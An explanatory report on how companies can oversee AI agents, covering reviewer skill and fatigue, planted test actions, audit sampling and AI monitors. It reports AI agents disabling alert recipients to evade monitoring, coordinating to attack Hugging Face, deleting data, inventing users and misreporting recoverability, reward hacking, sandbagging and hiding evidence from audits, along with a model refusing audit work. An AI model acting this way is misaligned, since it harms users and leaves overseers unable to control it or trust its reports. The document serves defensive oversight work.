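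*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest measures only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. For the company, those cases might be irreversible actions.

Alerts pose a further problem that the meal pictures didn't, because the reviewer always knows that the monitor has flagged the action. Having the reviewer judge first can hide the monitor's score and reasons, but not the flag itself. The company could show the request, the action and the log, have the reviewer write down a provisional verdict, and only then reveal why the monitor flagged the action.

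### Do reviewers lose their skill?

Reviewers who rely on software every day may get worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen.

Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The fall was 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5).

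This was an observational study, so other changes could explain the decline. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients, and the two periods were at different times of year. Once AI was available, the patients still examined without it may also have differed from those examined before. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

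A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
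| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before. The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the software but didn't clearly keep the gain. The trial had too few doctors to rule out a moderate loss, and its results are consistent with a fall of about five points among the experienced ones.

The two studies also measured different things, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it in other examinations. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. That would not help the invented company much, because its reviewers use the monitor every day and would have to manage without it at short notice during an outage. They are more like the Polish doctors, though reading an agent's log is a different skill from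 spotting a polyp.

### Burnout

Reviewers may also lose interest in the work or leave. *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (Sundaramurthy et al., 2015) draws on six months of anthropological fieldwork in a company's SOC. It attributes burnout to a cycle involving analysts' skills, freedom to act, creativity and growth in the job. Managers give little freedom to analysts whose skills they doubt. Those analysts then follow fixed procedures, learn little and give their managers no reason to trust them more.

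The researchers found that the same model fitted their notes from a university's SOC. Fieldwork like this can show how problems make each other worse, but two SOCs are too few to show how common the cycle is or which part of it matters most. If the account is right, a company that only reduces the number of alerts may still lose its analysts, because they would have no more say in how they work.

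### Mitchell and colleagues' proposals

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. Some of their evidence is early or indirect, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They propose six groups of remedies, and the support for them varies.

| Group | Proposals | Support |
|---|---|---|
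| Friction | Record a view before seeing the advice; choose whether to see it; answer questions such as what would change your mind; verify before a consequential step | Buçinca and colleagues' experiment supports the first two as part of a set. The case for the others is weaker. |
| Design of decisions | Limit what the agent may do without approval; review related actions in one batch; let software check whatever needs no judgement | Mostly reasoning and practical experience. Users' higher rejection rate for plans than for single commands is suggestive. |
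| Monitoring of reviewers | Track review times, disagreement and requests for more evidence; plant known errors; audit old decisions; check whether the agent's style changes as the reviewer tires | Mixed. Tracking requests for evidence and changes in the agent's style are new ideas without tests. |
| Training | Practise the task without AI; learn to read AI output critically; learn to notice one's own fatigue | The Polish study gives a reason for unaided practice but doesn't test it. |
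| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Experiments support breaks and short periods of manual work. |
| Roles | Choose people with the right expertise; keep approval separate from those who benefit; remove output targets | Mainly argument, in line with Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. |

Training alone is a weak remedy. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which measures applied while doctors were making a decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about their biases did.

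Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 flight-simulator experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues as evidence for rotating between assisted and unassisted work. People who took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes caught more of the automation's failures once it was running again. The experiment was short, but it tested this kind of rotation directly.

Even the better-supported proposals need trials in real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, such as the meal task.

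Monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the danger that managers may use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that fast closures count against them can leave each alert open for two minutes, and review time then stops being a useful measure.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent using approvals as a sign of success, tired reviewers who approve confident, easily skimmed summaries will teach it to write more of them. Nobody has shown the whole loop in operation, but a company can avoid the risk by checking a sample of approvals before training on them.

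### Working rules for the company

Any reviewer should be able to stop an agent immediately, without asking a manager or the agent's user. The company should put this in writing, name who may restart the agent, and promise not to penalise reviewers for stops that were reasonable given the information available. The stop control should halt one agent without halting the others, and reviewers should try it in a drill.

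Time for practice and training has to come on top of the spare capacity that the staffing plan keeps for bursts of alerts. Protecting three hours a week would take a tenth of each reviewer's 30 productive hours, so the company would need 19 reviewers on duty instead of 17 to avoid longer waits.

Rotation should take reviewers away from the queue altogether. They could trade places with the investigators who receive their escalations, or spend a week repairing the rules that cause the most false alerts. Repairing rules also gives them some control over their workload, which matters if Sundaramurthy and colleagues are right about burnout. When reviewers return, they need time to read about what has changed before they judge any alerts.

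Reviewers can practise without the monitor's help by working through old cases once a month, using only the user's request and the raw log. They write down what the agent did, whether the user had authorised it and what they would do in response, then compare their answers with what investigators later established. Some cases should be ones the monitor missed. No study has established that once a month is enough, so the company should schedule practice more often if reviewers struggle without the monitor.

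## Testing whether reviewers catch what matters

Practising on old cases shows a company how well its reviewers judge them when they have time and know someone will mark their answers. It doesn't show how much harm they stop on an ordinary day, because that also depends on what the monitor flags and how soon somebody opens the alert.

### The end-to-end measure

A harmful action gets through unless the monitor flags it, a reviewer opens the alert in time and the reviewer recognises the harm. Multiplying the three rates gives the share of harm that people and software stop together:

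share of harm stopped = monitor's recall × share of true alerts reviewed in time × reviewers' recall

The invented company's agents take 10 harmful actions a day, and its monitor catches 83% of them. The table shows how many the company stops if its reviewers catch 80% of the harmful actions they see, or only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's permission study.

| Reviewers' recall | All true alerts reviewed in time | Half reviewed in time |
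|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.6 of 10 | 3.3 of 10 |
| 13.6% | 1.1 of 10 | 0.6 of 10 |

Because the rates multiply, a change that raises one can still lower their product. Suppose the company drops its monitor's second stage to catch 93% of harmful actions. The queue grows to about 8,500 alerts a day. Reviewers can still read only 408 of them in time, so if they read in no particular order, they open about 5% of the true alerts. At 80% recall, they stop 0.4 harmful actions a day instead of 6.6.

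A review is "in time" only if someone can still prevent the harm. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) divides the delay into the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but that the review happens about 30 minutes later. By then, the agent's code may already be part of the project, so the share of actions reviewed in time can be low even when nearly all of them are monitored.

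*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also proposes planting flaws and measuring the share that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. At the hypothetical company, with 80% recall and no late reviews, that share would be 34%. According to the paper, nobody has published such a test of the reviewers who back up AI companies' monitors.

The test has to cover every step from the action to the reviewer's screen, because an alert can also be lost before it reaches the reviewer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an agent that emptied the lists of people who receive alerts while the monitor kept recording its findings.

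### What everyday records can show

Most companies record how many alerts their reviewers approve or close, and how long they take. These figures can't show whether the reviewers are effective. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 alerts, two of which are true. Both close 98, escalate two and average ten minutes per alert. Their records look the same even if one escalates the two true alerts and the other escalates two false ones.

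Average review time can hide how unevenly a reviewer divides it. A reviewer who closes nine alerts in a few seconds and spends 100 minutes on the tenth averages about ten minutes per alert, the same as one who spends ten minutes on each. Asking people how carefully they read is no substitute for a test either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read agents' permission requests carefully, but that figure doesn't show how many dangerous requests they would refuse.

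Records are more useful for showing that something is wrong. Three patterns deserve attention:

- **An ageing backlog.** The number of open alerts can stay the same while reviewers deal with the easy ones and leave the hard ones at the bottom. The age of the oldest alert reveals this.
- **Decisions faster than reading.** The better version of the courier alert is about 140 words long and takes over half a minute to read. Someone who answers it in five seconds hasn't read it.
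- **No reversals.** *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't really reviewing.

The last pattern means little until a reviewer has judged enough cases. With 17 people on duty, each judges about 24 alerts a day and will see no true alert on about six days in ten, so a day without an escalation is normal. After ten working days, the chance of having seen no true alert is below 1%, so a reviewer who has escalated nothing in that time has probably missed at least one.

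A reviewer with a high reversal rate may be overruling correct decisions, so the rate doesn't prove good work. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading individual cases, including the reviewers' reasons, alongside the rates.

A company can also learn from mistakes that surface later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people found each defect in AI-written work during review, after review or once the work was in use. If reviewers found 30 of the 50 defects a company knows about, they caught at most 60% of all defects, because there may be others that nobody has found yet.

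### Threat image projection

Airports have long tested the officers who search for rare threats. Their X-ray machines can project a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. Typically, 1% to 4% of bags get one. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added an image to that bag. If so, the officer examines the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, colleagues search the bag or test it for explosives.

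The system records the share of planted threats that each officer detects. It also gives officers practice and makes threats less rare, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. In the European Union, officers who score below a set level must take more training.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. They first asked how many threats an officer must be shown before their score is reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in officers' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than luck.

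About 100 planted threats per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, need at least 0.8, which took 214 threats on average. Scores rose towards 90%, perhaps because the officers became more skilled or came to recognise the pictures. As they rose, the test became less informative because the officers' scores differed less. In the last six months, a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 threats, more than any officer saw.

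The researchers then compared these scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the same officers. An officer whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. This is good evidence that the planted images measure a relevant skill, although it comes from a single airport.

Officers caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted ones. An officer who detects 90% of planted threats will therefore probably miss more than 10% of real ones. The scores also leave out false alarms, so a high score may partly reflect a tendency to flag items more readily.

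### How artificial threats mislead

Some planted images look fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 of them. They judged that 24% had visible faults, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these problems. The problems were far more common when the system put the threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%).

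In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested how much the faults matter by having 83 officers search the same 600 images with and without the threats. Officers detected a threat about 6.5 percentage points more often when it lay at an odd angle to everything around it. Only about one image in six had this fault, so removing it would raise the airport's overall miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%.

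Faulty images therefore inflate the scores only slightly. Officers may still learn to look for the faults instead of the threats. Buser and colleagues warn that an officer who learns that the system planted nothing may assume the bag is safe. They want airports to keep running covert tests, partly because these also check hand searches.

Planted threats can also show when people start to miss more. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of planted threats in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when officers had a heavy workload.

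### Planting harmful actions in the queue

The company can use the same method by planting harmful agent actions among the real ones, in a form that can't take effect. It should copy them from past incidents and use believable user requests and file names, since reviewers would easily recognise a folder called "test_delete" as a test. Reviewers should know that the tests happen but not when, and should learn the answer soon after their decision. *Human review*, part of the audit guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, similarly suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information.

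If the company plants 120 test actions upstream of the monitor, about 100 should become alerts, so the same test measures both the monitor and the reviewers. Planting two a day would take about two months and raise the share of true alerts only from 2% to about 2.5%. Planting 50 a day would be faster but would make reviewers look better than they are, because it would reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when they are rare.

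Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the planted alerts. How precisely the company then knows their true recall depends on the number of cases:

| Caught | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 76% to 84% |

Planting four times as many cases makes the interval about half as wide. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted cases, the company can say that it stops between 5.9 and 7.2 of its 10 daily harms. This assumes that the monitor's recall is exactly 83%, that reviewers open every alert in time, and that the planted cases are as hard as real ones. If reviewers catch 75 of 100 in the next test, the drop could easily be due to chance.

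These numbers are large enough to judge the team but not individual reviewers. Giving each of the company's 24 employed reviewers 100 planted alerts would take more than three years at two a day. If managers ranked individuals after a handful of tests, the rankings would mostly reflect luck.

### Checking what the monitor cleared

Planted actions test only for the kinds of harm somebody thought of. To find other kinds, the company has to examine real actions that raised no alert. It could pick 300 at random and have someone investigate each one properly.

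If all 300 are harmless, that shows only that the true rate of harm is probably below 1%, because the 95% upper limit is about 3/n when a random sample of n cases contains no harm. The monitor clears about 99,600 actions a day, so a 1% rate would mean nearly 1,000 harmful actions a day.

The actual number in the example is 1.7 a day, or about one in 59,000 cleared actions. Reviewers who sampled 300 cleared actions a week would find one every 195 weeks on average, or nearly four years. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to examine about 176,000, which would take over 29,000 hours at ten minutes each.

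Random checks are still useful for finding large failures, such as when the monitor has stopped examining one team's agents and many of their actions are harmful. For rare harm, choosing actions by risk works better. Suppose 2,000 of the cleared actions each day delete live data or send files outside the company, and these include 1.2 of the 1.7 missed harms. A weekly sample of 300 from this group would find a missed harm about every six weeks.

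A risk-based sample doesn't represent all the agents' actions, so the company has to weight the results. It checked about one in 47 of that week's high-risk actions, so each harmful one it finds represents about 47 harmful actions. It should also keep a small random sample, because the risk-based one leaves out actions that seem safe.

Partial checks work much better on faults that persist, such as an exception that hides too many alerts, than on harmful actions, which happen once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and notices a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32% in one audit (0.4 × 0.8) but 69% over three, because the fault remains from year to year. If the auditor worked through the controls in turn, three audits would cover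 all 20 and find the fault at least 80% of the time, but the organisation would then know which controls came next.

### Random audits of agents that hide evidence

An AI agent might also exploit knowing when checks will come. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses economic theory to work out when random audits would deter such an agent. The paper is mathematical, includes no experiment and has not been peer reviewed.

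In their model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one that benefits it more. If it takes the unauthorised action, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding the evidence. The agent's developer decides how often to audit and how heavily to penalise a violation. The penalty lowers the agent's score on its training objective, the quantity it is trained to maximise. The agent knows the odds of an audit and picks whatever benefits it most on average.

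The audit rate that would deter the agent is:

audit rate needed = (gain − cost of hiding) / (chance that an audit finds the evidence × penalty)

The developer has to calculate the required audit rate for every way the agent could hide evidence, and use the highest. Suppose the gain is 10 and the penalty is 1,000. If the agent hides nothing, an audit finds the evidence 80% of the time, so auditing 1.25% of actions is enough. If the agent can give up 2 of its gain to hide evidence and lower that chance to 10%, the developer has to audit 8%.

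Rare audits can therefore deter every agent in the model, but only under three conditions. First, some evidence must survive the agent's attempt to hide it. If the agent in the example could erase all the evidence at a loss of 2, no penalty or audit rate would deter the agent. Second, the agent must be unable to learn beforehand which actions the developer will audit. Third, the penalty must be able to exceed the reward for the task. If the worst outcome were losing a reward worth 20, the required audit rate would be an impossible 400%.

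More auditing can also make the remaining violations harder to catch. At an audit rate of 0.2%, the agent in the example does best by breaking the rules openly, and audits catch it 0.16% of the time. At 0.3%, it does better by hiding the evidence, and audits catch it only 0.03% of the time. So if audits find fewer violations, the agents may be committing fewer or hiding more of them.

When an agent can erase evidence, Gans and Holden recommend making violations less attractive, for instance by giving credit for stopping when a task has no authorised solution. They apply their theory to a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, stopping earned nothing, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification. The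 theory fits this incident, but explaining one incident that was already known doesn't test it.

Real agents may not calculate like the one in the model, and a penalty on paper may not change what a trained agent prefers. A company that buys its agents usually can't set their training objective, so the most useful part of the model for that company is the condition about evidence. This condition doesn't depend on the agent being so rational, because nobody can audit an action that left no trace, however the agent chose it.

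### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

The agent's own log is often the only full record of what it did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the log lists three emails but the mail gateway, the server that handles all outgoing mail, recorded four. A reviewer who saw only the log could not know about the fourth.

Records can be incomplete without any attempt to deceive. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 software frameworks for running agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. In 19 of 28 runs with one group of models, the widely used framework SWE-agent refused some of the model's attempted actions and recorded neither the attempt nor the refusal. Most records were sound, but 33 of the 365 that the researchers compared with an outside record would have misled a reader.

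Having a second agent read the first one's account doesn't solve this. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that no audit can detect a false record if it relies only on the audited agent's narrative. The invented company should therefore take its evidence from the mail gateway, database server and file store, and keep those logs where the agents don't have permission to change or delete them. It should also choose which actions to audit after they have happened, so that agents can't find a list of them beforehand.

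### A schedule of tests

Before running the test, the company should decide what it will do in response to each result, because a bad score is easy to explain away afterwards. The limits below are starting points, and a hospital or a bank might need stricter ones.

| When | Test | Result that calls for action | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | Send one harmless test action that should raise an alert | The alert doesn't reach a reviewer | Hold high-risk actions until someone repairs the path |
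| Every week | Measure the age of the oldest alert and the share reviewed before harm could begin | Less than 95% in time for two weeks running | Add reviewers at busy times or reduce repeated alerts |
| Every week | Investigate 300 cleared actions, 250 chosen by risk and 50 at random | Any serious harm | Find out why the monitor missed it, and make it more sensitive to that kind of action |
| Every quarter | Plant 120 harmful actions | Reviewers' recall clearly below 80% | See below |
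| Twice a year | Have outsiders run covert tests and compare the agents' logs with independent records | A missed attack or a missing action | Repair the gap and repeat the test |

At ten minutes each, the weekly investigations would take about 50 hours, which is nearly two reviewers' work. The company should also repeat the planted test whenever it changes the monitor, the agents or the way alerts look.

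"Clearly below" means the whole interval lies under the target. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted alerts, their true recall is probably between 50% and 69%, so the company should act. If they catch 75, the company should plant more cases before deciding.

If reviewers miss more planted actions on busy days, the team needs more people or fewer alerts. Better alerts or training are needed if misses are just as common on quiet days. When the monitor misses planted actions that reviewers would have recognised, a more sensitive threshold may be worthwhile, provided the team can still read the extra alerts in time.

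If reviewers recognise harmful actions but usually open the alert too late to stop them, the system should hold those actions until someone has decided. If reviewers see the request beforehand and still approve most planted deletions, even after the company has improved the alerts and the training, their approval isn't protecting the database. The company should then remove the agent's permission to delete or make the deletion reversible.

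## Supervising AI monitors that watch AI agents

Unlike a radiologist, who can look at the same mammogram as the software that scored it, a reviewer who supervises an AI monitor often can't read the whole record that the monitor examined, because doing so may take more than a week. The monitor and the agent are also both AI models, so they may make the same mistakes.

### Records too long to read

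An agent's transcript contains the user's request, the agent's reasoning, its commands and the results. AI developers measure a transcript's length in tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. A transcript of a million tokens would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 50 hours to read.

Long transcripts make AI monitors less reliable too. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites research by Martin and Roger in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. A monitor that missed 2% of such actions in a short transcript might therefore miss 4% to 60% in a long one. A company whose agents work for days should test its monitor on transcripts of that length.

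Agents also act faster than people can read. If an agent takes one action every five seconds, a reviewer who opens an alert after 30 minutes may have to deal with the consequences of 360 actions.

### Harm spread over many steps and agents

Some harm is hard to see in any single action. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an investor who spent days building software with Replit's coding agent and wrote his most important restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, invented 4,000 fake users to cover the damage and told him wrongly that he couldn't recover the data. Huang explains that people authorise tasks and safeguards check operations, while the harm appears in the outcome. A user can approve 47 operations in a row without anyone considering their combined effect.

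That explanation fits some failures better than others. Deleting 1,206 records is alarming by itself, and a rule requiring approval for deletions could have caught it. Gradual changes are harder to catch. For example, an agent at the invented company might get access to one more folder each week, always for a good reason. After six months it could read the payroll, although nobody had decided that it should.

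In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, lists four things that current monitors tend to miss: slow and persistent attempts, coordination that shows only across a group, agents that edit their own logs, and authorised tools used for unintended purposes. Coordination mattered when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A monitor that examined each agent separately could have missed the coordination.

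Examining everything together takes a lot of computation, so some designs use a lighter check to decide when a full audit is worthwhile. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested this on two small simulated groups of agents, with ten attacks and ten harmless runs for each. The selective audits caught all 20 attacks, raised no false alarms and used over 80% fewer tokens. But with only 20 harmless runs, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 14%.

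One of the paper's rules for flagging harmful behaviour lets suspicion build up over time, which suits slow harm. The rule added eight detections and one false alarm on one set of tasks, but two detections and five false alarms on another. A company would have to tune such a rule to its own agents and check it again when the agents' work changed.

### Telling cheating from honest failure

An agent that reports success without achieving it may have made a mistake, or it may have cheated by reward hacking, which means raising the score used to judge a task without doing the task. Mistakes are far more common, so a monitor that confuses the two will send reviewers many false alarms.

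Kezendirane built a small test of this distinction. An agent had to match four orders with their delivery records, and its visible score was the share of the orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by taking unfinished orders off the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. It could also make an honest mistake by entering wrong quantities. In one set of examples, all three behaviors produced a perfect score with only half the orders right. Software labeled each run by replaying it, undoing the suspected manipulation and checking whether the score fell.

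Several monitors then judged 60 runs by a small agent, including 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures. The last column gives the AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a cheating run as more suspicious than an honest failure whose score was also too high. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Monitor | Cheating caught | Honest failures flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, told to judge by the effect on the score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.64 |
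| Same model, told to look for the two known tricks | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to judge by the effect | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.98 |

Rewriting the small model's instructions mostly made it flag more runs, without making it much better at distinguishing cheating runs from the rest. The more capable Gemini model distinguished them better, but there were so few cheating runs that its AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.93. The fixed rules did best because they looked for exactly the two tricks that Kezendirane already knew about.

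In a third trick, which neither the rules nor the instructions mentioned, the agent completed extra orders that nobody had asked for, which raised the share of orders it completed. Gemini usually described this correctly but didn't flag it in any of the first 5 runs or the 25 new ones. The small model flagged all 25 new runs and none of 25 similar-looking honest runs, but its explanations described things that hadn't happened. A reviewer who checked such an explanation against the log would find it false and might then close a true alert.

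A monitor with a good catch rate can still produce alerts that aren't useful. A company could ask its monitor for a factual description, such as whether the agent did work outside the request, and have a person judge whether that was a problem. This would produce more alerts, since agents often do harmless extra work.

Extra evidence didn't reliably help the monitors either. When Kezendirane added a list of relevant changes to the full log, the small model's false alarms on honest failures rose from 10 to 20 under one set of instructions. When Gemini judged by the effect on the score, it caught 9 attempts with the list and 11 without it.

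### Benchmark scores and reviewer hours

Larger tests are more encouraging. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined reward-hacking material from eleven public datasets and had six models judge up to 5,021 responses from six of those datasets. The best model had an AUC of 0.962 and an accuracy above 93%.

But the monitors performed worse on the two datasets closest to an agent's real work, in which models use tools over many steps. The four strongest monitors with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on these datasets, and the share of reward hacking they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the number of steps may not fully explain the drop. Quan and colleagues also left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, a length a person could read in about an hour and a half.

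The test also shows why a company can't copy another company's monitor settings. Removing the recorded thinking from transcripts raised one small model's AUC from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered a stronger model's from 0.977 to 0.950. Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations from its Claude Code monitor may be right for that monitor but not for others.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, looked more closely at false alarms by rerunning METR's tests on agent transcripts that people had already labelled, with several current models as auditors. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Trying to catch every case produced many more false alarms. Two of Anthropic's newest models refused to read the transcripts, so a company that relies on a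 model as its monitor needs a fallback for refusals.

Even a 5% false-positive rate can create a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose the hypothetical company's 100,000 daily actions come from 1,000 sessions, and each of the 10 harmful actions occurs in a different session, leaving 990 harmless ones. If a monitor evaluates each session as a whole, it would wrongly flag about 50 sessions a day. A reviewer needs an hour to follow the roughly 100 actions in a flagged session, so these false positives would take about 50 hours to review each day.

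| False-positive rate | Where the rate comes from | False alarms a day | Hours of reading | Reviewers at 70% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, as tested by Quan and colleagues | 22 | 22 | 6 |
| 5% | The setting Hall and Thompson used | 50 | 50 | 12 |
| 35.3% | GPT-5 Nano, as tested by Quan and colleagues | 349 | 349 | 84 |

If an hour of a reviewer's time costs $50, the third monitor costs the company about $16,000 a day more than the first, which is probably more than the company would save by using a cheaper model. GPT-5 Nano tended to give harmless responses high suspicion scores, so a stricter threshold would reduce its false alarms. But the model would then catch fewer harmful responses, and it was already the worst of the six at distinguishing them from harmless ones.

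The first two rows involve less reading than the 68 hours the company's action-by-action monitor requires. But session-level monitoring isn't necessarily better, because its verdict may come only after the harmful action. The rates also come from tests of reward hacking and sandbagging, and could be worse for the harm the company cares about.

### Misconduct in 8,600 real sessions

Benchmarks contain far more misconduct than everyday work does. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions to find out how common misconduct is in practice. The sessions came from a public collection and from the research organisation Transluce's own use. A language model judged each transcript against written criteria, and a second model argued against every case the first called severe. The researchers reviewed disagreements and revised the criteria.

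About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of monitor evasion, which here means weakening a check or review without permission. About 2% contained a severe case of overselling success. In one example of overselling, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the tests were converted. "Severe" cases include blatant behaviour that did little damage as well as behaviour with serious consequences.

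The method was designed more to avoid false alarms than to find every case, so the true rates may be higher. The sessions were also not a random sample of all coding work. Still, the invented company's assumption looks reasonable given this result. With ten harmful actions spread over 1,000 sessions, 1% of sessions contain harm, about half the rate of either behaviour in the study.

Hall and Thompson think AI auditors are very useful for this kind of measurement, even where they aren't good enough to catch each case. If an auditor's error rates are known, the company can correct for them:

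share of bad sessions = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 65 of 1,000 sessions. The formula estimates that 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%, of sessions were bad, although the company still doesn't know which 20. Small errors in the assumed false-positive rate change this estimate a lot. With the same 65 flags, the estimate would be 0.7% if the false-positive rate were 6%, and 3.3% if it were 4%. People therefore have to check a random sample of flagged and unflagged sessions, or the estimate will mostly reflect a guess about the auditor's error rates.

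### When the monitor and the agent share a blind spot

The benefit of a second monitor depends on how much its misses overlap with the first one's. If each monitor missed 17% of harmful actions independently, both would miss only about 3%, and the company's undetected harmful actions would fall from 1.7 a day to 0.3. If both missed the same actions, the second monitor would add false alarms without catching any more harmful actions.

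An agent and its monitor may have similar training if they come from the same developer. METR found some evidence of a related problem after the Hugging Face attack, when it used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to help analyse what OpenAI's agents had done. Hall and Thompson report METR's finding that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing without questioning it. A model from another developer might have done no better. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models go easier on others from the same company.

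An agent can also influence what reviewers consider normal. Help Net Security describes an analysis in which researchers at Oxford and SaferAI point out that a coding agent usually submits its work with its own account of what it did and why. Reviewers then tend to accept the stated intention. Over months, people and software come to judge the agent's new work against its earlier code and tests, so a consistent blind spot can end up in the tests that should reveal it.

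A company can measure how much two monitors' blind spots overlap by giving both the same planted cases and counting the ones that both miss. It should also use a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, such as comparing the agent's report with the mail server's log.

### Where people stand in developers' own monitoring

AI companies use their own agents heavily, and in most of the processes they have described, people become involved late. The descriptions below come from different months in 2026, and the companies may have changed their practices since.

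| Arrangement | Position of the person |
|---|---|
| OpenAI reviews internal coding sessions with an AI monitor, about 30 minutes later | Observer of whatever the agent has finished by then |
| Anthropic's staff read about 30 summaries a week from a layered monitoring system | Observer |
| Users of OpenAI's long-running model can see more of its work and control it | On the loop, as long as they are watching |
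| Claude Code blocks actions by itself and returns to the user after repeated blocks | Observer at first, then in the loop |
| A human auditor examines an Anthropic model before release | In the loop for the release, if it waits for the auditor's verdict |

Late review is riskier when a company introduces a new model because, as Help Net Security explains, the monitor may still apply rules written for the old one. The figure of thirty summaries a week doesn't show what share of the work people examine, because one summary may cover many sessions.

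OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained for long tasks and let some staff use. The model's persistence helped it with difficult problems but also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. It failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, the company built new tests, improved the model's training for long tasks, added monitoring of whole runs, and gave users more visibility and control.

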